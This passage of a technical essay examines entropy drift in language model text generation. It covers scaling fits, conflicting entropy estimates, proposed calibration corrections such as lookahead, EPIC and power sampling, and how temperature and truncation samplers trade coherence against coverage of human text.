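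| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of $-b$, reducing the error tenfold requires $10^{1/b}$ times the scale. When the exponent is zero, no increase in scale is enough. The predicted value for stories, $b=0.10$, means ten billion times the scale. The newer families' fitted values mean about 50 million times for text ($b=0.13$) and about 720 times for code ($b=0.35$).

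Smaller improvements are feasible, however. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of −0.13 cuts the error on text roughly in half, and an exponent of −0.35 cuts the error on code by about 82 percent. Larger models in the newer families therefore drift less, but the benefit on ordinary prose is small for the extra computation. In the older families, size made almost no difference on prose.

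Cao and colleagues suggest that the newer families improve faster because of their training data, especially a late stage of training on less varied, higher-quality text. Their experiment can't confirm this, because only Pythia's developers have made the details of their training data public.

### How well does the toy model explain the results?

Both the predicted and fitted exponents show code improving faster than prose, but there is little other evidence for the theory. It predicts different exponents for Wikipedia articles and stories, but the fitted exponents are about the same. The comparison therefore has effectively two points, prose and code, which differ in many ways besides word frequencies. For example, code has a strict grammar, and one early line can determine much of what follows. Cao and colleagues say that more datasets are needed to establish the relationship.

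The positive exponent for WikiText is a harmless error. It implies that more training data makes derailing more likely, but with any finite vocabulary each term $p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$ shrinks as $m$ grows, so $r$ can only fall. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and the vocabulary is unlimited, the terms $1/i^\alpha$ add up to infinity, so they can't form a probability distribution and the formula doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues also simulated finite vocabularies with $\alpha$ at 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and found slopes slightly steeper than the formula's. A better prediction for WikiText is therefore a small negative exponent, which is also nearer to the −0.13 they measured in the newer families.

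A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a rare item. The simulations match the formula only until the number of training tokens reaches about a third of the vocabulary size. Real models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and train on trillions, so they see practically every token many times. Taken literally, the theory implies that they almost never derail. Cao and colleagues reply that the same reasoning should apply to concepts, which may be as unevenly distributed as words. This is plausible, since there are always more obscure people, places and events to write about. But nobody has measured the power law for concepts in these datasets, and the estimates of $\alpha$ come from common words, while the theory is about rare ones.

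The theory also describes the amount of training data, while the experiments vary the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that developers increase both in proportion, but Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data. If drift depended only on how many items appeared once in the data, all the Pythia models would drift equally on code. The fitted exponent of about −0.2 suggests that larger models also learn more from the same data, an effect the toy model leaves out.

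The measurements don't depend on the toy model. Even if rare items have little to do with drift, larger base models in these four families accumulated error on prose almost as fast as smaller ones.

### Why do other studies find too little entropy?

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Scharringhausen asked 18 models to write essays on about 1,070 topics, including countries, capitals, apple varieties and mammals. He accessed the models through two online services and left every setting except temperature at its default. He compared their output with the Open American National Corpus, a collection of written and transcribed spoken American English. He estimated entropy at 0.716 bits per word for written English, 1.255 for spoken English, and 0.618 for the models' combined output at temperatures up to 1.

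The two findings conflict as claims about language models in general. Log loss is never below the entropy of human text, so a base model whose entropy exceeds its log loss also has higher entropy than human text. But Scharringhausen found that model text has lower entropy than human writing. Differences in post-training, sampling and estimation can explain the conflict.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference between Scharringhausen's results and those of Cao and colleagues. Scharringhausen tested chat and reasoning models, while Cao and colleagues mainly tested base models and found that instruction tuning usually lowers entropy. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next-token choices in base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of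 a response it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports an average entropy of between 1.1 and 1.3 bits per token, or a little over two effective choices, in long stories by post-trained Qwen3 models. Human text is much less predictable to a model. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a log loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 13 effective choices. The texts and models differ, but the gap is too large for topic alone to explain.

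Sampling settings can also change the result, even for a base model. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens that together make up at least 90 percent of the probability, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose ten tokens share 90 percent of the probability equally and ten thousand others share the last 10 percent equally. Truncation then reduces the effective number of choices from about 28 to ten. The discarded tokens are also the ones most likely to produce the strange contexts that cause derailing.

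With this setting, Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. Their models include Llama 2 and Llama 3, in which Cao and colleagues saw entropy rise when sampling from the full distribution. Truncation is the most likely reason for the difference, although the prompts also differed. Yang and colleagues used exam questions, news headlines, story plots and random strings, and entropy fell even on the random strings.

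In another experiment, partway through a text, they replaced everything the model had written with random tokens and let it continue. Entropy jumped, as the toy model of derailing predicts, but fell again as the model kept writing. A bad context therefore doesn't have to derail a model permanently, at least when truncation keeps out new unlikely tokens. Repeating the test with full sampling would show whether recovery depends on truncation.

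### Problems with measuring entropy from finished text

The remaining difference is how the researchers estimated entropy. Cao and colleagues used each model's own probabilities. Scharringhausen had only the text, so he estimated the uncertainty of the next symbol with one to six symbols of context, fitted a curve to these estimates and extrapolated it to unlimited context.

This method needs far more text than Scharringhausen had. He calculated the sample size by assuming an alphabet of about 45 characters, which gives 8.3 billion possible six-character contexts. Most contexts in a corpus of several million words appear only a few times, which makes the next character look more predictable than it is. At a temperature of 1.5, the estimated entropy was below zero, which is impossible. He attributes this to a small sample from one of the two services, but the estimate was also negative for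 the other, which produced 10.6 million words at that temperature.

The units are doubtful too, because Scharringhausen's figures look much more like bits per character than bits per word. An entropy of 0.716 bits per word would leave fewer than two effective choices for each word of English. The log loss of 2.56 nats per token equals 3.7 bits, or roughly 0.9 bits per character if a token has about four characters, though log loss is only an upper limit on entropy.

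Still, the shortage of text probably doesn't explain his main finding. Small samples push the estimate down, and his sample of human writing, at 11.5 million words, is far smaller than the models' combined output of about 90 million. The gap is wider when the samples are closer in size. Mistral's models, with 15 to 16 million words at each of the three lowest temperatures, have estimates between 0.43 and 0.46. The choice of topics is a bigger concern, because eighteen models writing essays on the same list of countries and apples will repeat one another, while the human collection covers many genres.

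Other ways of measuring finished text give conflicting results. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compares human and machine text using 200 samples. GPT-2 found the machine text easier to predict, with a perplexity of 30.2 compared to 40.0 for the human text. But the machine text was less predictable when measured with gzip, which compresses files by finding repeated strings. Gzip reduced the machine text to 58.7 percent of its original size and the human text to 54.1 percent. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) instead reports that model text compresses better than human text and that the difference grows with length, although the two have similar entropy.

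These numbers can help distinguish machine text from human text, but they can't show whether a model's uncertainty matches its log loss, because none of them is the entropy in the definition of calibration. GPT-2's perplexity on another model's text depends on how well GPT-2 predicts that model, and gzip detects repeated strings but not whether a sentence makes sense.

### Newer models and longer texts

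All four families in the scaling experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and 1,024 tokens is short compared with what people now ask models to write. The stories in *Lost in Stories* are several times longer, with one small Qwen3 model averaging about 4,900 words. That model's low entropy shows that a post-trained model can write text of that length without the rise in entropy seen in base models, but it isn't evidence about how the corresponding base model behaves. Yang and colleagues included a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, and again found that entropy falls with length, but only with truncation.

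Allen G. (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem*, tested 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters on tasks that include long reasoning, long-form writing and coding. At the default temperature of 1, most methods of choosing the next token performed about equally well. At a temperature of 2, which gives unlikely tokens much more probability, coding agents that used top-p sampling fixed none of 100 software issues. With top-nσ, whose pool of candidate tokens stays small as the temperature rises, they fixed 46 to 62. Current models can therefore still fail badly when sampling lets in enough unlikely tokens. However, these task scores don't measure the gap between a model's entropy and its log loss, and a model can pass a coding test even when that gap is large in either direction.

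## Can the drift be corrected without making the model a worse predictor?

In principle, the drift can be corrected by adjusting a single number. Braverman and colleagues proved that reweighting the probabilities a model assigns to texts can remove any chosen average difference between its texts and human text, including the gap between entropy and log loss, without raising the log loss. But the exact correction requires a sum over every possible text, so practical methods have to approximate it.

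### Why the best fit is also calibrated

Let $f(w)$ be any number that can be computed from a text $w$, such as its length or how many commas it contains. The correction multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends on $f$:

$$q_\alpha(w)=\frac{e^{\alpha f(w)}\,q(w)}{Z_\alpha},\qquad Z_\alpha=\sum_w e^{\alpha f(w)}\,q(w)$$

The adjustable number is $\alpha$ (which has nothing to do with the power-law exponent in the toy model of derailing), and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive $\alpha$ favors texts with a high $f$, a negative $\alpha$ favors texts with a low one, and $\alpha=0$ leaves the model as it was. Over a whole text, the log loss of the new model is

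$$T\,L(p,q_\alpha)=T\,L(p,q)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p f+\log Z_\alpha$$

The derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ is the average of $f$ over the new model's own texts, so

$$T\,\frac{dL(p,q_\alpha)}{d\alpha}=\mathbb{E}_{q_\alpha}f-\mathbb{E}_p f$$

Differentiating again gives the variance of $f$ over the new model's texts, which is never negative. Log loss is therefore a convex function of $\alpha$, and its minimum is where the derivative is zero. At that point, the model's average of $f$ equals the human average. Log loss can't have risen, because $\alpha=0$ was one of the options. (A minimum exists if the human average lies strictly between the lowest and highest values of $f$ among the texts the model can write.)

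For example, suppose 10 percent of a model's texts repeat a sentence word for word, but only 2 percent of human texts do. Let $f$ be 1 for texts with a repeated sentence and 0 for others. The best $\alpha$ is about −1.69, which multiplies the weight of each repetitive text by 0.18. Their share falls to exactly 2 percent, and log loss falls by 0.05 nats per text. The correction is easy to apply by discarding each repetitive text with probability 0.82 and drawing another.

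The proof holds even if the model is bad. It covers only the average of $f$, so the corrected model might still repeat sentences that no person would repeat.

### From any average to the entropy

To calibrate entropy, Braverman and colleagues take $f(w)=-\log q(w)$. The factor $e^{\alpha f(w)}$ is then a power of $q(w)$, so the correction raises the probability of every text to the same power. With the exponent written as $1+\alpha$, the corrected model is

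$$q_\alpha(w)=\frac{q(w)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

An exponent above 1 sharpens the distribution and corrects upward drift, while an exponent below 1 flattens it. For any text,

$$-\log q_\alpha(w)=-(1+\alpha)\log q(w)+\log Z_\alpha$$

The left side averages to the new model's log loss over human text and to the new model's entropy over its own text. At the best $\alpha$, $\log q(w)$ has the same average over both kinds of text, so the log loss equals the entropy. Calibration also brings the model's entropy close to that of the language, since the gap between them is now the new model's KL divergence from human text, which is no larger than the original model's.

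Correcting the drift usually lowers log loss only slightly, because the drift adds little to it. The 2019 preprint gives a lower bound on the improvement, but that bound is too large by a factor of about $T$. Suppose a model writes a perfect text half the time and 1,000 random words the other half, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a true perplexity of 20. Under the preprint's formula, correcting this model would lower its log loss by at least about 0.065 nats per token. But the model gives every human text at least half its true probability, so its log loss is at most $\log 2$ nats per text, or 0.0007 nats per token, above the lowest possible value. Dividing the preprint's bound by $T$ fixes the error.

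### Why ordinary temperature is different

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a text with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A has four equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Each of the four texts that start with A therefore has probability 0.15, and the one that starts with B has probability 0.4.

Sharpening the next-token probabilities by squaring them gives A a weight of 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16, so the probability that the first token is A rises to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives A a total weight of $4\times 0.15^2=0.09$ and B a weight of 0.16, so the probability of A falls to 0.36.

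Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the exact relation between the two. In the notation used here, the next-token probabilities of the sharpened model are

$$q_\alpha(w_t\mid w_{<t})\propto q(w_t\mid w_{<t})^{1+\alpha}\,\zeta(w_t),\qquad \zeta(w_t)=\sum_{w_{>t}}q(w_{>t}\mid w_{\le t})^{1+\alpha}$$

The first factor is ordinary temperature. The second, $\zeta$, measures how concentrated the rest of the text would be after each candidate token. In the example, it is $4\times 0.25^2=0.25$ for A and 1 for B. Its logarithm is $-\alpha$ times the Rényi entropy of the rest of the text, a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to likely outcomes. Unlike ordinary temperature, sharpening whole texts therefore penalizes tokens that leave the rest of the text uncertain.

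The difference between sharpening next-token probabilities and sharpening whole-text probabilities matters most when errors persist. In the derailing model described earlier, 63 percent of 1,000-token texts derail into random words. Suppose that until it derails, the model chooses among 20 equally likely words. Raising its next-token probabilities to the power 1.01 reduces the share of derailed texts only to 58 percent. Raising whole-text probabilities to the same power reduces it to about 1 percent, and those texts usually derail within the last few dozen tokens. Each random word makes a text about 2,500 times less probable than a sensible word would, so even slightly sharpening whole-text probabilities suppresses long stretches of random words.

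One could also choose the ordinary temperature that minimizes log loss. This would not raise log loss, but it would calibrate the wrong quantity. The derivative of the loss with respect to temperature would depend on the difference between human and model choices of the next token after human-written text, where a base model is already close to calibrated. The fit would not use the contexts in which drift happens.

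### Why the exact correction is out of reach

A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, and $Z_\alpha$ is a sum over all of them. Computing the sharpened probability of even one next token requires a similar sum over every possible continuation.

Discarding and redrawing texts worked for repeated sentences, but it doesn't help here. Sharpening a distribution this way means keeping each text with a probability that depends on how probable it is relative to the most probable text. Suppose a typical text has a log-probability of −2,500 nats and the most probable one has −500. Even if one raised the probabilities only to the power 1.01, one would keep a typical text with a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion.

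### Looking one word ahead

Braverman and colleagues proposed an approximation that looks only one word into the future. For each candidate word, it computes how uncertain the model would be about the word after it, and adjusts the candidate's probability accordingly:

$$q_\alpha(w_t\mid w_{<t})\propto q(w_t\mid w_{<t})\,\exp\left(-\alpha\,H(W_{t+1}\mid w_{\le t})\right)$$

With this sign, a positive $\alpha$ penalizes words that lead to higher entropy, as needed to correct upward drift. (The preprint omits the minus sign from the formula but explains that a positive $\alpha$ suppresses such words.) The normalizing sum now covers only the vocabulary, so the calculation is feasible. Doing it directly is still slow, because the model has to process every candidate word to find the entropy that follows it.

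The general proof applies with one change. Fitting $\alpha$ to minimize log loss still can't make the model a worse predictor, but the fit now matches the average entropy one word ahead, after a human-written passage and a single word chosen by the model. The proof doesn't cover how the model behaves after it has written hundreds of words, so only an experiment can show whether the correction reduces drift.

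Braverman and colleagues tested the correction on their LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank. The perplexity of its generated text fell by almost 20 points, closing a little over half the gap to the model's perplexity on human text. They didn't report the corrected model's log loss on human text, so only the theorem rules out an increase.

They also printed samples from a transformer trained on news, before and after calibration, and described the calibrated ones as more concise and better structured. The comparison is biased toward calibration, because they picked opening phrases for which the original model had written unusually long texts. A second sample from the original model would probably have been shorter too. The calibrated samples aren't reliably true. One describes a company that makes games for the "PlayStation (R) BRAVIA family of video game machines", but Bravia is a brand of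 televisions.

### Looking ahead to the end of the text

Cao and colleagues asked whether any procedure could calibrate entropy in a reasonable amount of time, meaning time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text, without raising log loss. They proved that one exists, given an assumption about how well a model can learn to predict entropy. Their adjustment uses the *future entropy*, the uncertainty of the whole rest of the text:

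$$q_\alpha(w_t\mid w_{<t})\propto\exp\left\{(1+\alpha_t)\log q(w_t\mid w_{<t})-\alpha_t\,H_{q_\alpha}(W_{>t}\mid w_{\le t})\right\}$$

This closely resembles the exact formula for sharpening whole texts, but uses ordinary entropy in place of Rényi entropy. Cao and colleagues derive it as an approximation for exponents near 1. Each position $t$ has its own $\alpha_t$.

The future entropy depends on the adjusted model, which itself depends on the future entropy, so Cao and colleagues work backwards from the last token. Nothing follows that token, so they can fit $\alpha_T$ directly by minimizing log loss at that position. They then take human-written openings, add a candidate token to each, sample endings from the adjusted model and record the average negative log-probability of those endings. They train a predictor on these measurements to estimate the future entropy from the opening alone.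 They use it to fit $\alpha_{T-1}$, then repeat the process back to the first token.

Suppose each predictor has an average error of at most $\delta$ nats, and the fitting of each $\alpha_t$ stops when the slope of the log loss is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the final model $\tilde q$ satisfies

$$\left|H(\tilde q)-T\,L(p,\tilde q)\right|\le 2T\delta+\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t),\qquad L(p,\tilde q)\le L(p,q)$$

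With $\delta=0.05$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the gap is at most 0.1 nats per token whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000.

The proof replaces human tokens with model tokens one at a time. It starts with text written entirely by a person, for which the average negative log-probability is the log loss. The model then writes the last token, then the last two, and so on, until it has written the whole text and the average is the entropy. Fitting $\alpha_t$ ensures that the replacement at position $t$ changes the average by at most $2\delta+(1+\alpha_t)\varepsilon$. Adding the $T$ changes gives the bound. This argument doesn't work with one-word lookahead, which ignores how a choice affects the rest of the text.

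The guarantee on log loss holds even if the predictors' estimates are useless, because the fit can set $\alpha_t=0$ and leave that step unchanged. Bad estimates only weaken the calibration.

Cao and colleagues didn't run the procedure, which they call impractical. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50 million predictors. Each predictor has its own training set, and each example in that set requires sampling several endings.

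The assumption about prediction is also more demanding than Cao and colleagues suggest. They argue that the task is fairly simple because a predictor only has to turn a passage into a single bounded number. If 1,000 tokens remain at 2.5 nats each, that number is about 2,500, and an error of 0.05 nats would be 0.002 percent of it. Neural networks might reach a relative error of a few percent, which would allow the entropy and log loss to differ by far more than the drift the procedure is supposed to remove. The theorem shows that calibrated entropy and low log loss don't fundamentally conflict, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve both with a realistic amount of compute.

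### EPIC: four tokens ahead

Ahmed and Singh developed a practical method called EPIC. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by $e^{-\alpha H_k}$, where $H_k$ is the original model's entropy over the next $k$ tokens after that candidate. Their calibration experiment uses $k = 4$. The same $\alpha$ applies at every step, and it can be negative if the model's entropy is too low.

Computing $H_k$ for the whole vocabulary at every step would be far too slow. EPIC avoids most of this work with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each candidate's log-probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. This selects each candidate with exactly the right probability. EPIC also subtracts a penalty of $\alpha H_k$ from each total. If the penalty must lie within a known range, a candidate whose total before the penalty is below the highest by more than the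 width of that range can't be selected, so EPIC drops it without computing its entropy.

How much computation this saves depends on how tightly the entropies are bounded. For four candidate tokens with entropies known only to lie between 0 and $\log 50{,}000$, and with $\alpha=0.2$, Ahmed and Singh's formula gives nearly 6,000 entropy calculations per token. With tighter limits they estimate only four. They call the sampling exact, but their tighter limits come from the amplification bound of Braverman and colleagues, which restricts an average over texts. The entropy after a particular candidate can fall outside these limits, and EPIC might then drop the candidate that exact sampling would have chosen. The entropies are also estimates, each based on two to four sampled continuations.

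EPIC aims at calibration, and Ahmed and Singh prove that the best $\alpha$ can't raise log loss. As with one-word lookahead, the proof matches the average lookahead entropy after human-written text. Two further gaps separate the proof from the method. The fitting procedure uses one normalizing constant for all texts, whereas EPIC normalizes at each step with a constant that depends on the preceding text. Ahmed and Singh also allow the fit to use text from a larger model instead of human text, in which case the guarantee is about log loss on that model's text. They report no log loss after the correction.

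Ahmed and Singh report that EPIC's entropy closely follows the target, with much less error than the standard truncation methods. This is better evidence than the theorem that EPIC limits drift, because it concerns text the model generated. However, EPIC can't correct excess and insufficient entropy at the same time. With a positive $\alpha$, the factor $e^{-\alpha H_k}$ always favors lower entropy, so it makes a repetitive continuation more likely, although Ahmed and Singh say that EPIC makes both repetition and gibberish less likely.

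The effects on quality are encouraging but modest. On story prompts from WritingPrompts, an AI judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from min-p sampling 58 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for top-k and 51 percent for top-p. EPIC's stories also shared less wording with one another. On a subset of GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, EPIC answered 85.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 79.3 percent when the model always chose the most probable token. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/82, which suggests that the subset had 82 questions. If so, EPIC answered five more questions correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

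### Sampling from a power to get better answers

Karan and Du (2025) arrived at the same family of distributions for a different purpose. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, they raised a base model's whole-text probabilities to the fourth power to help it solve more problems without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, states the premise that answers with a higher probability under a base model tend to be right more often.

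To sample from the sharpened distribution, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which avoids computing $Z_\alpha$. They generate a block of 192 tokens, choose a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it. They then accept the new version $w'$ in place of the old version $w$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{q(w')^{4}\;r(w\mid w')}{q(w)^{4}\;r(w'\mid w)}\right\}$$

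where $r(w'\mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$. The unknown constant would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. After ten such attempts they add another block. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the sharpened distribution exactly, but the number needed can grow exponentially with length. Karan and Du estimate that their settings generate about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

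Later methods are faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor $\zeta$ for the eight most probable tokens by sampling eight continuations of each. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many candidate texts in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. A candidate loses weight whenever it passes through a context where the next token is uncertain, so this method also penalizes entropy during generation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that sharpening mainly changes a few high-entropy decisions, and they concentrate the rewriting there.

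Azizi and colleagues compared several of these methods on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are the percentages of problems solved in MATH500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | Time, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 64.0 | 1 |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 76.2 | 28 |
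| Sampled continuations | 70.8 | 75.6 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Parallel candidates | 71.5 | 78.1 | 1.6 |

More than half of the improvement comes from ordinary low-temperature sampling. Looking ahead adds another eight or nine points on MATH500 and four to six on HumanEval. Karan and Du reported a much larger gain for the same model on HumanEval, from 32.9 to 62.2 percent. The gains differ mostly because Azizi and colleagues measured a higher baseline, 64.0 percent before any sharpening.

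A small example from Ji and colleagues shows why looking ahead can help. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts to plan with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95 percent of the time and guessing 55 percent, so ordinary sampling is right 71 percent of the time. A temperature of 1/4 makes the model guess more often and raises accuracy to 74 percent, while sharpening whole texts with an exponent of 4 raises it to 86 percent. The benefit depends on the confident path being correct. If planning led to the wrong answer 95 percent of the time, the same sharpening would lower accuracy from 35 to 31 percent.

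None of this work aims at calibration. Karan and Du chose the exponent of 4 because it gave the best benchmark results, and Ji and colleagues and Azizi and colleagues kept it. They measured accuracy and the variety of answers but not log loss on human text. Since log loss is convex in the exponent, raising it past the calibrated value makes prediction worse. For example, in the toy language with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an exponent of 4 lowers a perfect model's entropy from 0.922 to 0.007 bits per word and raises its log loss from 0.922 to 2.40, which is worse than the uniform model's 1.585.

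Real models may respond less dramatically, but one experiment shows the kind of damage too little entropy would cause. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method, with an exponent of 4, to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10 percent, the same as with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 30 problems from 2025, it rose from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, about the same as always choosing the most probable token. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. The experiment used longer blocks than Karan and Du did, at 512 tokens, but the same ten rewriting attempts, so the samples may have been further from the intended distribution.

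## What is lost when temperature, truncation or post-training stops the drift?

Developers usually stop the drift by lowering the temperature, discarding unlikely tokens before each draw, or training the base model further, all of which take much less computation than looking ahead. Each method can keep long text coherent but also tends to make the model cover less of what people write. Temperature and truncation change only how tokens are drawn, so the model's original probabilities remain available for prediction. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, so what is lost is harder to recover.

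### Four ways to adjust one draw

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The siege lasted for". It gives "days" a probability of 50 percent, "weeks" 20, "months" 15, "years" 6 and "hours" 4. Another 500 tokens, most of them nonsensical here, share the remaining 5 percent equally.

A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. The figures below are percentages.

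| Setting | days | weeks | months | years | hours | 500 others, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 60.1 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Top-k, $k=3$ | 58.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 54.9 | 22.0 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 52.6 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 24.2 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 41.4 |

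If every step had the same probabilities as this one, an unadjusted sample of 20 tokens would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 500 unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.8 the chance is 13 percent, and with any of the three truncation settings it is zero. But top-k also removes "years" and "hours", which are good continuations.

The truncation methods differ most at high temperatures. When applied after a temperature of 1.5, top-p has to admit 380 of the 500 unlikely tokens to reach 90 percent of the total probability. Min-p excludes all 500, because its cutoff is 5 percent of the top token's probability, or about 1.2 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy was 18.4 percent with min-p, 0.7 percent with top-p and zero without truncation. At 0.7, top-p was slightly more accurate, with 36.1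 percent to min-p's 35.2 percent.

The choice between truncation methods may matter less than this suggests. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that min-p's advantage disappeared in a re-examination that tested the same number of settings for each method. It also points out that almost every truncation rule in use keeps some number of the most probable tokens, so the rules differ only in how many they keep. In the paper's own tests at a temperature of 1, two rules almost always produced different texts, but their accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs compared.

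### How much of the tail is noise?

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explained truncation as a correction for the way models hedge. A model that gives zero probability to a word that then appears has an infinite log loss. Training therefore pushes it to put a little probability on every word, including words that no one would write. They describe the result as a mixture,

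$$q(w_t\mid w_{<t})=\lambda\,p(w_t\mid w_{<t})+(1-\lambda)\,u(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

where $u$ is close to uniform and $\lambda$, which can depend on the context, is close to 1. Truncation tries to recover the words that $p$ allows. They illustrated the problem with a model that conditions on the previous four words. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, its text turned into nonsense as soon as it drew a word that never followed those four in training, because the next context was then unfamiliar too.

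On this account, a good rule keeps every word with substantial probability and compares small probabilities with the rest of the distribution. Top-p can break the first requirement. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with $p=0.95$ removes every other continuation. A fixed minimum probability breaks the second requirement and can remove reasonable words, since thousands can follow "The" and each has a tiny probability. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a minimum that falls as the entropy $H$ of the next token rises, $\min(\epsilon,\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H})$. With $\epsilon=0.0009$, the minimum is 0.0009 in the siege example but only 0.000003 when 10,000 words are equally likely.

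Removing the tail would do no harm if it were only a hedge. In that case, human writers would never use the 500 unlikely tokens in the siege example, and discarding them would lower log loss by 0.05 nats. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often people use tokens from the tail. They ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and counted the tokens that each truncation rule would have made impossible to generate.

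| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Model probability excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 8.8% | 8% |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 4.7% | 4% |
| Fixed minimum of 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |

People used the excluded tokens about as often as the models predicted, so very little of the tail's total probability can be excess. With top-p at 0.9, a 100-token passage of human text contains on average almost nine tokens that the model could not have generated. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, the lost tokens were disproportionately content words, which carry most of a sentence's meaning.

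But these figures don't rule out the hedging account. They are too coarse to detect a surplus of 0.1 percent per token, which was enough to derail most 1,000-token texts in the earlier example. The tail's total probability can also be right while its individual probabilities are wrong. A human writer who uses a rare word picks one that fits, whereas a model drawing from the tail may pick any of thousands that don't. Truncation removes the rare words that fit along with those that don't, because it depends only on the model's probabilities.

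### Why not write the most probable text?

Removing unlikely tokens may help, but always writing the most probable text can produce text unlike a typical sample. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* with a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But the chance of 100 heads is less than one in $10^{22}$, while the roughly $10^{28}$ sequences with exactly 60 heads have a combined probability of 8 percent.

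Nearly all the probability lies in the *typical set*, the sequences whose negative log-probability per flip is close to the entropy. For this coin, the entropy is 0.67 nats per flip. The all-heads sequence has a negative log-probability of only 0.51 nats per flip, so it is too predictable to be typical. The most probable text is atypical in the same way. In machine translation it is often the empty string, and in open-ended writing it tends to be dull and generic.

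Meister and colleagues proposed that text seems human when its negative log-probability is close to the model's entropy. To test this, they had people rate human-written stories and news summaries alongside versions that models generated in several ways. The human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too predictable. However, fewer than 5 percent of the texts were clearly less predictable than the entropy implies, so the experiment provides little evidence about text that is too surprising.

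Their hypothesis is close to entropy calibration, but it is stricter because it concerns each text, not just the average.

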